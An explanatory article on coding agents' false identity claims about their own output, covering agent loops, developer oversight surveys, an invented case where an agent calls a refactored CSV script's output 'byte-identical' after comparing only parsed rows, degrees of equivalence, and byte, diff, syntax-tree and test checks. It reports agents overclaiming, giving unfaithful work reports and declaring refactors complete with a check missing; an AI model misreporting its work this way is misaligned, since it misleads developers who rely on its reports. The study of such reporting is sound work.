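# False claims of exactness by language models about their own output

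## What models say about their own work

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to edit documents and, increasingly, to write software. The model usually delivers the work with a few sentences about it, such as "I fixed the typo and left the rest of the file unchanged" or "all tests pass". A statement that a model makes about its own output or actions is a self-report.

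Some self-reports are identity claims, which assert that two things are exactly the same, byte for byte or word for word. Computers store files as bytes, and two files are byte-identical when they hold the same bytes in the same order. Any difference in spacing, line endings or the encoding of accented letters means they are not byte-identical. A model that has rewritten a program and seen it give the same results on a handful of inputs can report "byte-identical output", although those tests don't establish that. A self-report that goes beyond the evidence available to the model is an overclaim. Most published measurements concern overclaims and misreporting in general, and false identity claims have been little studied.

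### From tokens to a closing report

Language models process text as tokens rather than letters. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, a coding tool from OpenAI. Software converts the prompt, which is the text the model receives, into tokens, which are integers that index a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words. The model then produces new tokens one after another, and software converts them back into text. A model produces the sentence "the output is byte-identical" the same way it produces any other sentence, and this doesn't require anyone or anything to compare two files.

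A language model on its own can only produce text. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. It can do this because of the harness, the software around the model. The harness sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, which stop when the model produces a message to the user without requesting a tool. Bolin's example of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

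In the loop that Bolin describes, control returns to the user when the model writes a closing message, and no step compares that message with the files on disk. The model may have run a comparison earlier, in which case the result is in the prompt when it writes the report, but it may not have. Once the conversation passes a certain size, Codex compacts it, replacing the accumulated record with a shorter one, so on long tasks a model may report on its early work from a condensed version.

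*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome. The transcript is the full record of the agent's messages, commands and command results, and the outcome is the state of the world when the agent has finished. For example, an agent may write "Your flight has been booked" at the end of a transcript, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

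Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. The logs contain the users' prompts, the agents' replies, the tool calls and their results, and, for some sessions, the model's intermediate reasoning. The transcripts are long, with 2 million tool calls in total, or about 110 per session. More than 45% of the calls are shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and their effects may not appear in the finished code.

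### What the user reads

Few people will read through 110 tool calls to check one sentence at the end. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the agent's report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. It can also be the only account available to an agent that later resumes the task, so a false sentence can pass unchecked from one session to the next. They did not measure how often either happens. Other researchers have asked developers about their habits, and the answers support the claim that developers often rely on the report alone, though far from always.

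Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some skimmed the agent's summary of its changes and moved on if it looked sensible, and one said, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" Another, who works on software that other teams build on, reads and approves every line. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The interviewees mostly gave their agents small tasks, where not watching the agent work is less risky.

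A larger and more recent survey shows more care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when necessary. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be somewhat lower. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the amount of code, and only 20% log or audit what their agents do. The amount of agent-written code is also growing. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, the share in which the agent wrote practically all of the code the developer kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

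*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which ten developers added features to an unfamiliar application with an agent's help. One participant got 112 of 136 automated tests to pass, which was close to the best result and far above the group's average, and said afterward, "I didn't really look at any files." This is one extreme case and doesn't show how developers in general work, but it does show that someone can hand in mostly working software while knowing only what the agent and the tests reported about it.

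This matters mainly because closing reports are often unreliable. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they examined, though they did not count identity claims separately.

### A file two bytes longer

The following case is invented, but each step follows from Python's documented behaviour. A script saves a small table as a CSV file, a plain-text format. It joins the fields of each row with commas and adds a line feed, the character that ends a line on Linux and macOS. A user asks a coding agent to tidy up the script, and the agent replaces the hand-written joining code with `csv.writer`, the standard library's tool for writing CSV files.

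```python
# before
with open("people.csv", "w", newline="") as f:
    for row in rows:
        f.write(",".join(row) + "\n")

# after
with open("people.csv", "w", newline="") as f:
    csv.writer(f).writerows(rows)
```

The agent runs the original and refactored scripts on a table with two rows, (id, name) and (1, Ana). It reads the two output files back with Python's CSV reader, sees that the rows match, and reports that the refactored script's output is byte-identical to the original's.

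It is not. The documentation of the csv module for Python 3.14, in the copy that Debian distributes, gives the default line ending of `csv.writer` as a carriage return followed by a line feed, two characters where the old script wrote one. In hexadecimal notation, where each pair of digits is one byte, the files look like this:

```
before   69 64 2c 6e 61 6d 65 0a      31 2c 41 6e 61 0a       14 bytes
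after    69 64 2c 6e 61 6d 65 0d 0a   31 2c 41 6e 61 0d 0a    16 bytes
```

The byte `0a` is the line feed and `0d` is the carriage return. Each line is one byte longer in the new file than in the old one (9 and 7 bytes, up from 8 and 6), so a table of a million rows would be a million bytes longer.

The two extra bytes come from `csv.writer`, not the operating system. Python normally translates line endings to suit the machine it runs on, but the setting `newline=""` turns this off. Otten (2021) demonstrated this on a Python mailing list, in *Terminating "\M" characters with regard to csv.DictWriter*, by writing a nine-character text with two different line endings to a file on Windows and reading back the same nine bytes.

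The agent's check missed them because it compared only the files' parsed rows, which do match. Python's CSV reader accepts either a carriage return or a line feed as the end of a line, so it splits both files into the same two rows.

A careful human reviewer could easily have missed the carriage returns too, because they come from a default inside the library and don't appear in the new code. That default has surprised people for years. In 2019 a user on Python's bug tracker asked whether a line feed alone would be better, but Python 3.14 still writes both characters.

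Passing `lineterminator="\n"` to `csv.writer` restores the original 14-byte file. Python's built-in "unix" style for CSV files also ends each line with a single line feed, but it puts quotation marks around every field, which brings the file to 22 bytes. Even with the right line endings, the two scripts produce the same output only for tables like this one, where no field needs quotation marks. Given the name "Ruiz, Ana", the old script writes the comma without quotation marks and produces a row with three fields, while `csv.writer` quotes the name and keeps it as one field. That is an improvement, and probably the reason for using `csv.writer`, but it still changes the output.

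### Who relies on the exact bytes

The false word does no harm to someone who only wants the rows. A spreadsheet or database that reads the file through a proper CSV parser will load the name as Ana either way.

A two-byte difference does matter for a checksum, which is a short code that a program computes from all the bytes of a file. A recipient can compute it again to confirm that the file arrived intact. If the user has published the checksum of the 14-byte file, the 16-byte file will fail the comparison, and the recipient cannot tell from the failure whether the cause was a harmless line ending, a damaged download or tampering. A digital signature, which ties a file to its issuer, will fail verification in the same way.

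Many test suites store a copy of a program's output from when somebody last judged it correct, then run the program again and compare the new output with that copy. If the comparison is byte by byte, the new script fails, and a developer who has just read "byte-identical" will look for the fault somewhere else. In this case the false report is worse than no report, because it leads the developer to rule out the true explanation from the start.

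Caches, which save the results of computations for reuse, can also depend on exact sameness, and Bolin describes such a case in Codex. OpenAI's servers reuse earlier computation on a prompt only where the new prompt begins with exactly the same content as the old one. An early version of Codex did not always list its tools in the same order. The lists were equivalent, but the different order caused cache misses, so the servers had to repeat the computation.

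Exact quotation raises the same issue outside software. If a model copies out a passage for a historian and wrongly labels the copy word for word, the historian may print a sentence that the original author never wrote.

Other users do not know whether they need the exact bytes or only the parsed rows. Suppose a colleague's shell script splits each line at the comma and looks for rows whose second field is "Ana". In the new file, that field is "Ana" followed by an invisible carriage return, so the script finds nothing. The colleague only wanted the rows, but the script depended on the bytes. If the model had reported that the parsed rows match and the line endings have changed, instead of calling the file "byte-identical", the user would have had a reason to ask around.

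How the two files match, what the agent checked, and how confident it was entitled to be are separate questions. The files parse to equal rows but are not byte-identical, and there are several degrees of sameness in between. The agent compared only the parsed rows of one small table, never the bytes. The matching rows were good evidence for a claim about rows but very weak evidence for a claim about bytes. If `csv.writer` had happened to end its lines with a plain line feed, the same report on the same evidence would have been true of those two files, but the agent would have had no better grounds for making it.

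## Byte identity, functional equivalence and the degrees between them

Whether the 14-byte file and the 16-byte file are "the same" depends on which differences the speaker ignores. Programmers usually mean one of six relations, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Relation | When it holds | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same bytes | Both files have the same length and the same byte at every position | Nothing in the contents |
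| Same text after a stated normalisation | Both texts have the same bytes after the same named clean-up, such as turning all line endings into line feeds | Whatever the clean-up removes |
| Same syntax tree | A parser for the language builds the same structure from both texts | Spacing, comments |
| Same behaviour on all inputs in a stated range (functional equivalence) | Both programs do the same thing for every input in the range | Names, algorithm, all of the text |
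| Same behaviour on the inputs tried | Both programs do the same thing for each input that somebody ran | Anything, on inputs that nobody ran |
| Same numbers within a tolerance | Corresponding numbers differ by no more than a stated amount | Small numerical differences |

Functional equivalence is easy to confuse with agreement on the inputs tried. Two programs are functionally equivalent if they do the same thing on every input in a stated range. They agree on the inputs tried if they do the same thing on every input in that range that somebody has run. Functional equivalence guarantees this agreement, but the agreement guarantees functional equivalence only when every input in the range has been run. That is feasible for a function of a single byte, which has 256 possible inputs, but not for a function of two 64-bit integers, which has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

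Tolerance fits the order least well. Exact agreement entails agreement within any tolerance, but a tolerance can apply over the whole range or only to the inputs tried. A proof that two programs stay within a billionth of each other on every input is in most ways more useful than exact agreement on five inputs. Agreement within a tolerance is also not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.01, 1.000 matches 1.008 and 1.008 matches 1.016, but 1.000 does not match 1.016. An agent that rewrites a program several times, and compares each version only with the one before, can therefore drift well away from the original even though every comparison passes. The other five relations are transitive as long as the normalisation, the range and the inputs stay fixed.

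### Accents and reordered keys

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, has two ways to write é. One is a single character, which is `C3 A9` in UTF-8. The other is a plain e followed by a combining accent, which is `65 CC 81`. The two look the same on screen but have different bytes. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026), part of the standard, classes such pairs as canonically equivalent, meaning that they represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike. Software can test for this equivalence by converting both texts to the same normal form and comparing the bytes. Normalization Form C writes é as the single character and Form D writes it as e plus the accent, and either form works if it is used for both texts.

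The normalisation form has to be stated because some forms remove many more distinctions between characters. Forms KC and KD also merge characters that Whistler calls compatibility equivalent, which may differ in appearance or behaviour. They turn a superscript 9 into an ordinary 9, so 2⁹ (512) becomes 29. Whistler warns against applying these forms blindly to arbitrary text.

Two programs with the same normalised text usually have the same syntax tree, but this is guaranteed only if the normalisation preserves everything the language treats as meaningful. A parser builds the tree by working out which parts of the text belong together, and most parsers drop spaces and comments along the way. In Python, `total=a+b` and `total = a + b  # sum` give the same tree. However, `len("é")` returns 1 if the é is stored as a single character and 2 if it is stored as an e followed by a separate accent.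 The two versions are the same text under Form C, yet they have different trees and behave differently. Stripping leading spaces would do little harm to most C code but would break a Python program, where indentation marks which lines belong to a loop. Plain unaccented English text avoids the Unicode problem because none of the four forms changes it.

Two programs with the same syntax tree nearly always behave the same way under the same interpreter. The exceptions are programs whose behaviour depends on their layout. For instance, adding a blank line at the top of a file shifts the line numbers in its error messages.

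Whether two texts in JSON, a format for structured data, are equivalent can depend on the program that reads them. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines an object as an unordered collection of names with values, and an array as an ordered sequence. By that definition, `{"id": 1, "name": "Ana"}` and `{"name":"Ana","id":1}` are the same object in different bytes, while `[1, 2]` and `[2, 1]` are different arrays. However, Bray notes that JSON libraries differ in whether they expose the order of an object's names to the program that calls them. If a program uses that order to arrange the columns of a table, reordering the names will reorder the columns.

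A digital signature needs fixed bytes, so people who sign JSON need a standard way to write it. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) specifies one that sorts property names, drops optional whitespace, writes each number in a fixed format and leaves arrays in their original order. Two JSON texts then count as the same if their canonical forms have the same bytes. The number format can change digits. In the specification's example, 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333 and 4.50 becomes 4.5. Accented letters are left unchanged, so two files that differ only in how they encode é still differ after canonicalisation. An agent that reports "the JSON is identical after normalisation" hasn't said whether digits or accents may have changed.

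### Faster, with the same answers

Functional equivalence depends on the range of inputs and on what counts as behaviour, two choices that speakers often leave unstated. For example, two Python functions that add up the whole numbers from 1 to n may be equivalent under one set of choices but not under another.

```python
def slow(n):
    return sum(range(1, n + 1))

def fast(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
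```

Both return 5050 for n = 100 and agree for every n from zero up, though `fast` takes far less time for large n. People normally count only the returned value as behaviour, because if running time counted too, no optimisation could preserve behaviour. The range of inputs matters more, because for n = −3 `slow` returns 0, having nothing to add, while `fast` returns 3. A test with n = 1, 10 and 100 would miss this difference. Similarly, the rows from the two CSV scripts match only for tables in which no field needs quotation marks.

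Researchers also call programs functionally equivalent when they have only shown that the programs agree on the inputs tested. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, had six models rewrite short Python programs to make them either faster or simpler. They ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and called the pair functionally equivalent if every output matched. Such a match is decent evidence of equivalence, but a mismatch on one more input would show that the programs are not equivalent.

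Of the 3,538 rewrites they analysed, 933 (26%) gave a different output from the original program on at least one input. Yet 202 of these had passed every test that came with the original programs, which averaged between 3 and 21 tests per program depending on the collection. Those 202 would count as equivalent if judged by the original tests alone, so the result depends on the choice of inputs. Most of the models, including GPT-4o, are well behind those of late 2026, so the 26% is a poor guide to current models. The models also returned only code, without commenting on it, so these failures of equivalence are not false self-reports.

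Optimisation problems ask for the best choice under given constraints. *SOVER* (2026) points out that here, too, two formulations can produce equal answers from a solver without being equivalent. "Buy at least 10 units as cheaply as possible" and "buy exactly 10 units as cheaply as possible" lead to the same order at ordinary prices. But if a supplier charges less for 20 units than for 10, only the first formulation allows the cheaper order.

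### Sums that depend on their brackets

Moving brackets to tidy up a calculation can change its result. Walking Randomly's *Floating point addition is not associative* (2014) demonstrates this in Python. To 17 decimal places, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 prints as 0.60000000000000009, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) prints as 0.59999999999999998. Computers usually store fractions in a fixed number of binary digits, which can't represent 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly, and every addition rounds its result to the nearest number that fits. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives slightly more than the stored value of 0.3, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives exactly 0.5. The two final totals are so close that no storable number lies between them.

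A program that prints its total to two decimal places shows 0.60 in both cases, so its output is byte-identical even though the underlying totals differ. A program that checks whether the total equals 0.6 takes a different branch in each case. The difference between totals isn't always tiny. With 10^30, −10^30 and 1, adding the first two numbers first gives 1, but adding the last two first gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. An agent that reorders a sum therefore can't assume that the result stays within a tolerance.

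The comparison tool may itself apply a tolerance. In the discussion under the Walking Randomly post, a user compares the two totals with Mathematica's equality operator and gets True, although Mathematica displays one as 0.6 and the other as 0.6000000000000001. Python returns False for the same comparison.

The same rounding affects language models on a large scale. They run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum into parts, add the parts in parallel and then combine them. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran the same models on the same inputs while varying one condition at a time. When the GPU type, software, number format and batch size (the number of requests processed together) were all fixed, the results were identical to the last bit, even on different physical cards of the same type. Changing the batch size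 generally changed the numbers for a given request, because the software then split the sums differently, but the content of the other requests had no effect. Major updates to the mathematical libraries shifted values inside the model by 1 to 5%. Repeated runs under fixed conditions differed only for certain routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

Cankaya held the text fixed and compared the numbers the model computed, so the experiments don't measure how often the generated text would change. A small numerical shift changes the text only when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, but everything after the changed token may then differ too. People who use a model over the internet usually can't see the batch size or the type of GPU. The same model and prompt therefore don't guarantee the same output, even with all deliberate randomness turned off.

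### Source, binary and output

Many identity claims mislead because they are true of one object while the listener has another in mind. A programmer writes source code, a compiler translates it into a binary file of machine instructions, and the binary produces output when it runs. Any of these can stay the same while another changes.

Renaming a local variable in a C program changes the source but normally not the binary, provided the compiler leaves out debugging information, because machine instructions refer to storage locations rather than names. Unchanged source can also produce different binaries, which is a well-known nuisance. Reproducible Builds is a project that helps software distributors produce binaries that others can recreate exactly, and its page *Timestamps* identifies recorded dates and times as the biggest source of trouble. C's built-in macros `__DATE__` and `__TIME__`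 copy the date and time of compilation into the program. Reproducible Builds' *Notes about issue timestamps_from_cpp_macros in experimental* observes that any binary that uses them therefore changes with each build. According to *Reproducible builds* in the Linux kernel documentation, two copies of the kernel with the same code can also compile to different binaries if they have different commit identifiers, the labels that the version-control system Git gives to saved states.

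Identical source code guarantees identical behaviour only when the interpreter or compiler, libraries, inputs and environment are also the same. For example, `print(7/2)` prints 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. Inputs include everything the program reads, such as the clock, random numbers, files and the machine's language settings. A program that prints today's date will produce different output tomorrow, even if its source is unchanged.

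Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the specified artifacts. The environment usually includes the versions of all the software the program depends on, the compiler settings and some machine settings. Whoever makes the claim specifies which artifacts must match, normally the programs or packages and not the log files.

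Meeting that standard takes work, but it is possible at scale. *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) describes how the developers of the programming language Go removed ten sources of variation from the build process for its toolchain, which consists of the compiler and its accompanying programs. These included file paths embedded in the binaries and a data structure that returns its entries in varying order. Since August 2023, the result has been identical to the last bit, regardless of when or on which machine the toolchain is built. Andrew Ayer, an outside developer, has checked more than 2,672 builds of the toolchain, and all of them matched.

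### Why no tool can decide equivalence in general

A computer can check whether two files are byte-identical by comparing their lengths and then reading through both files once, stopping at the first difference. The check doesn't depend on what the bytes mean, and it always finishes.

No procedure can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. To see why, suppose somebody had written one. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write two more programs.

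```python
def t(n):
    a(i)            # run a on i and ignore the result
    return n * n

def square(n):
    return n * n
```

If `a` stops on input `i`, `t` then returns the square of n, but if `a` runs forever, `t` never returns anything, so `t` and `square` are equivalent only if `a` stops on `i`. The tool's answer would therefore reveal whether `a` stops on `i`. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program and input, so the tool cannot exist.

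The same argument works for functions other than squaring. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved the general result that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". For programs, this concerns any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on its text. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Equivalence to a given program is one such property.

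Rice's theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any two programs are equivalent, but one can still prove it for particular pairs. School algebra is enough to prove that `slow` and `fast` are equivalent for inputs of zero or more. Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle one could check every state they can be in, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. Showing that two programs differ is much easier, since it takes only one input on which they return different results.

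### What remains provable

Kappé (2025), in *On Propositional Program Equivalence (extended abstract)*, describes two ways around the obstacle: restrict the programs, or change what counts as equivalent.

Removing loops is a common restriction. *Does a Program Yield the Right Distribution?* (2022) proves that equivalence is decidable for loop-free programs in a small language for random processes, even with infinitely many possible inputs. *StacKAT* (2025) gives a procedure for deciding equivalence in a language that describes networks. The procedure converts both programs into simple abstract machines, puts these into a canonical form and compares the results, the same strategy Unicode uses for é.

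Equivalence provers are more limited on everyday code. *Completely Automated Equivalence Proofs* (2017) reviews earlier provers and finds that many could handle only programs without loops, only simple arithmetic, or only a bounded number of inputs or paths through the program. Some heuristics worked only when the two programs had similar text. That limit is serious in general but mild for refactoring, because successive versions of a program typically have similar text.

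Kappé takes the other route and changes the notion of equivalence. Two programs are propositionally equivalent if they do the same thing whatever their individual statements and conditions mean. The simplest example is that "if b then e else f" matches "if not b then f else e". A harder one concerns two programs that visit every node of a binary tree in order, one with three loops and one with a single loop. Reduced to their structure, they look like this:

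```
e; while b do f; while c do { g; while b do f }
e; while b or c do { if b then f else g }
```

Here `e` starts at the root with an empty stack, `f` stores the current node and moves left, and `g` takes a node back off the stack, visits it and moves right. The proof doesn't use these details, so the two programs perform the same actions in the same order for any choice of `e`, `f`, `g`, `b` and `c`. For programs built from ordinary branches and loops, an algorithm can decide this kind of equivalence in time nearly proportional to their size.

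The method misses every equivalence that depends on what the statements do. Adding 1 to x and then 2 has the same effect as adding 3, but the two are not propositionally equivalent. The method can therefore prove that two programs are equivalent, but not that they differ. An agent that has only rearranged branches and loops could in principle support the words "functionally equivalent" with a proof of this kind. It could not do so if it had replaced hand-written code with a call to a library, because equivalence would then depend on what the library does.

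### Verbatim, paraphrase and same meaning

Prose has fewer degrees of sameness. A verbatim copy has the same words in the same order. Most people would still call a quotation verbatim if its line breaks had moved or its straight quotation marks had become curly, so in practice the word ignores some differences in characters and layout, though people rarely specify which. If a model copies a French passage but changes how the accents are encoded, the copy is verbatim but not byte-identical to the original.

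A good paraphrase changes the words of a text but keeps its meaning, though there is no agreed test for whether it does. "Payment is due within 30 days" and "payment is due within a month" mean the same to most readers, but not to someone who receives the invoice on the first of February. Even a verbatim copy keeps the meaning only if it includes enough of the context. "The court rejected this argument" can become false when a writer places it after a different argument.

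### Identical, loosely speaking

A colleague who says that two reports are "exactly the same" rarely means that every byte matches. Such loose speech is normal and mostly harmless, because speaker and listener both know roughly which differences matter. If the user only wants the rows of a table, it is fair to say "the output is identical" when the rows match.

Using "identical" loosely stops being fair when the reader will rely on the literal sense, for example by publishing a checksum. The person reading an agent's report often has little else to go on, so they can't tell which sense the agent's evidence supports. Loose use is also much harder to defend for "byte-identical" than for "identical", because people add "byte" to rule out the loose reading.

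We can't safely assume that a difference is trivial. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* describes someone who compiles a program a second time and gets a different binary. The only difference may be "probably harmless", such as a timestamp or the name of the user who built it, but finding that out can take considerable work.

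## Checks that tell identity from equivalence

"Byte-identical" is the strongest claim an agent might make about a rewrite, and also the easiest to check. One short command can compare the two files, usually in well under a second. Equivalence is a weaker claim, but checking it takes far more work, and most methods leave some doubt.

### Comparing the bytes

On Linux and macOS, the command `cmp` reads two files in parallel and stops at the first byte that differs. With the outputs of the two CSV scripts saved as `before.csv` and `after.csv`, it stops at the first carriage return:

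```
$ cmp before.csv after.csv
before.csv after.csv differ: byte 8, line 1
```

If the files match, `cmp` prints nothing and exits with status 0. It exits with 1 if they differ and 2 if there is an error, such as a missing file. An agent that discards error messages and looks only at the printed output can therefore mistake a comparison that never ran for a match.

A pass from `cmp` shows that the two files held the same bytes when it read them. It doesn't show that the two scripts would write identical files for any other table. An agent could fairly report that "for this table, the two output files are byte-identical", but "the new script's output is byte-identical" sounds like a claim about every table.

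A SHA-256 hash is a 256-bit checksum, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Identical files always have the same hash, and the chance that two different files share one is about 1 in 10^77 unless someone constructed them to collide. A matching hash is therefore as good as `cmp` in practice, and the original file doesn't have to still exist. Someone can record the hash before an agent starts work and compare it afterward, even on another machine. A model can write 64 plausible digits without running a command, so a hash in a closing report is evidence only if the transcript contains the command and its result.

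A mismatched hash doesn't show what changed. The best tool for finding the change is a hex dump, which prints the bytes themselves, so an invisible carriage return shows up as `0d`. A hex dump is a poor way to confirm that nothing changed, because someone has to compare the digits by eye. It is also unwise to leave that comparison to a model. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, found agents good at spotting patterns but prone to mistakes in basic bookkeeping, such as working out a byte offset.

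### The right check on the wrong files

Byte comparisons hardly ever go wrong about the files they read, but these may not be the files that the claim is about. Both CSV scripts write to `people.csv`, so running the new one destroys the old one's output. An agent that thinks of this too late might do the following:

```
python old.py                # writes people.csv
python new.py                # overwrites it
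cp people.csv before.csv     # copies the new output
python new.py
cmp before.csv people.csv    # prints nothing
```

The comparison passes because both files came from the new script. Copying the file one line earlier would have saved the original and exposed the difference at byte 8.

A matching hash can also mislead when a program is compiled. Suppose an agent edits a C program, rebuilds it, and compares the binary's hash with the earlier one to show that the edit made no difference. If the build fails, the old binary is usually still in place, so its hash matches. The command `make; sha256sum app` computes the hash whether or not the build succeeded, while `make && sha256sum app` stops after a failed build. Even a successful `make` may rebuild nothing if the files' timestamps wrongly indicate that the binary is up to date. Deleting the old binary first avoids both problems.

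Two crashed programs can also produce a perfect match. If a shell command redirects a program's output to a file and the program crashes before printing anything, the file is left empty, and all empty files are byte-identical. Their SHA-256 hash always begins with `e3b0c442`, which helps identify this case.

Sometimes the comparison changes the contents before comparing them. By default, Python converts every line ending to a single line feed when it reads a text file, so an apparently exact comparison of the two CSV files succeeds:

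```python
open("before.csv").read() == open("after.csv").read()                # True
open("before.csv", "rb").read() == open("after.csv", "rb").read()    # False
```

The `"rb"` in the second line makes Python read the raw bytes. A reviewer could easily take the first line for a byte comparison too, because nothing in it refers to line endings. Similarly, if Git's automatic conversion of line endings is on, `git diff` may show no change in a file that has gained a carriage return on every line.

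It helps to test the check by adding a stray character to the new output and confirming that the comparison reports a difference. This exposes a stale build, because the hash stays the same when it should change. It exposes silent normalisation only if the deliberate change is one the tool removes, such as a line ending. It doesn't help if the original has been overwritten with the new output, because the altered output will differ from that copy just as it would from the real original. The only protection against that is to save or hash the original before editing.

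### Diffs with and without white space

`cmp` finds the first difference, while `diff` lists all the lines that differ. For the CSV files its output is puzzling:

```
$ diff before.csv after.csv
1,2c1,2
< id,name
< 1,Ana
---
> id,name
> 1,Ana
```

Both lines have changed, yet they look the same, because a terminal doesn't display the carriage returns. A hurried reader might blame the tool.

If plain `diff` prints nothing and reports no error, the files are byte-identical. If it lists changes, it can still show that the rest of the file is the same. An agent that reports "I fixed the typo and left the rest of the file unchanged" is right about the rest if the diff lists only the line with the typo.

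Options weaken this. `diff -w` ignores all white space, including carriage returns, so it prints nothing for the two CSV files. It also prints nothing for these two pieces of Python:

```python
# before
for price in prices:
    total += price
    print(total)

# after
for price in prices:
    total += price
print(total)
```

The first prints a running total after every price, and the second prints only the final sum. The milder option `-b` ignores changes in the amount of white space but not its complete removal, so it would detect this edit. It would miss the same edit inside a function, where the last line moves from eight spaces to four. A pass with either option is good evidence that a letter's wording is unchanged, but not that a Python program behaves as before.

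People also read diffs to judge whether a rewrite has kept a program's behaviour. How well this works seems to depend on how closely the new code resembles the old. Assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* removed one behavioural check from a finished refactor of a real codebase, then gave agents the result and the log of the session that had supposedly produced it. A hidden test showed whether an agent had restored the check. When the refactor had only moved code to new files, so that the log showed the old and new versions side by side, agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. When the refactor was a 2,782-line rewrite, agents from 12 models restored it in 8 of 74 sessions, and often declared the work complete without it.

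Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Agents restored the check in only 2 of 17 sessions on a shorter rewrite of 693 lines, but in all 11 sessions on a rewrite that had turned each old check into one matching rule. The sessions differed in other ways, so they don't isolate the cause, but they suggest that reading a diff is a decent way to verify moved code and often misses what a rewrite has left out.

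### Comparing syntax trees

An agent that has only reformatted a program can support that claim by comparing syntax trees. In Python this takes one line, where `old` and `new` hold the text of the two versions:

```python
ast.dump(ast.parse(old)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(new))
```

`ast.parse` builds the tree, and `ast.dump` writes it out as text, by default without line numbers. The trees match if the versions differ only in details such as spacing, comments, redundant brackets or single versus double quotation marks. Unlike `diff -w`, this check catches the `print` that moved out of the loop, because the parser places it elsewhere in the tree. Black, a widely used Python formatter, runs this kind of check on its own output by default.

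A pass doesn't show whether the comments changed. An agent could delete a licence notice, or a comment that makes another tool skip a line, and the trees would still match. A failure is also weak evidence that behaviour changed, since renaming one variable is enough to make the check fail. The two CSV scripts have very different trees, but somebody has to run them to find out whether they write the same rows.

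### What existing tests leave open

"All existing tests pass" is probably the most common evidence for a claim that behaviour is unchanged. A test runs code on particular inputs and compares the result with an expectation, so a pass shows that the new program meets that expectation on those inputs.

Suppose the CSV script came with ten tests, each of which writes a short table of names and reads it back with Python's CSV reader. None of the names contains a comma, so both versions pass all ten. Now add a row for "Ng, Ana", which has a comma like the earlier "Ruiz, Ana":

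```
old script    1,Ng, Ana         three columns
new script    1,"Ng, Ana"       two columns
```

The tests had missed both this change in the rows and the extra carriage returns. A colleague who has worked around the old fault by rejoining the second and third columns will now get an error or a mangled name. All ten tests would still pass, but it would be false to say that behaviour is unchanged.

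Test coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, doesn't reliably reveal such gaps. The functions `slow` and `fast`, which add the numbers from 1 to n, each have a single line of code, so one test with n = 10 gives both full coverage, even though they disagree at n = −3. Coverage helps find code that no test has run, but it doesn't identify untested inputs that take the same path and make two functions give different answers.

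A test can also run code without checking much about the result. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined the changes that five coding agents made to 86,156 test files in open-source projects between December 2024 and July 2025. In 80.2% of cases, the added lines contained no explicit check or only a weak one, such as whether a result exists. This figure overstates the problem somewhat, because an edited file may already have had good checks elsewhere. Among test files that agents created, the share with a strong check ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. All five agents are now more than a year old.

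Snapshot tests, which Banik and colleagues count as weak, are more useful for checking claims of equivalence. A snapshot test compares a program's output with a stored copy of earlier output. Passing one is weak evidence that a program is correct, because the stored copy may contain a mistake. But when the claim is that a rewrite behaves like the original, the original's output is the right standard, mistakes included. The snapshot has to come from the old program. If an agent takes the expected values from the new program, the tests will pass whatever it has changed.

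Test results are also limited to the environment in which the tests ran. *Tests All Passed, But AI Still Wrote Wrong Code*, a commentary on several scientific software projects, describes a change to the immunology program MHCflurry that passed its tests on a CPU and was merged into the main version, but failed three tests on a GPU.

### Differential testing

Differential testing runs a trusted old version of a program and the new version on the same inputs and compares what they do. The old version supplies the expected answers, so nobody has to write them down, and a computer can generate as many inputs as time allows.

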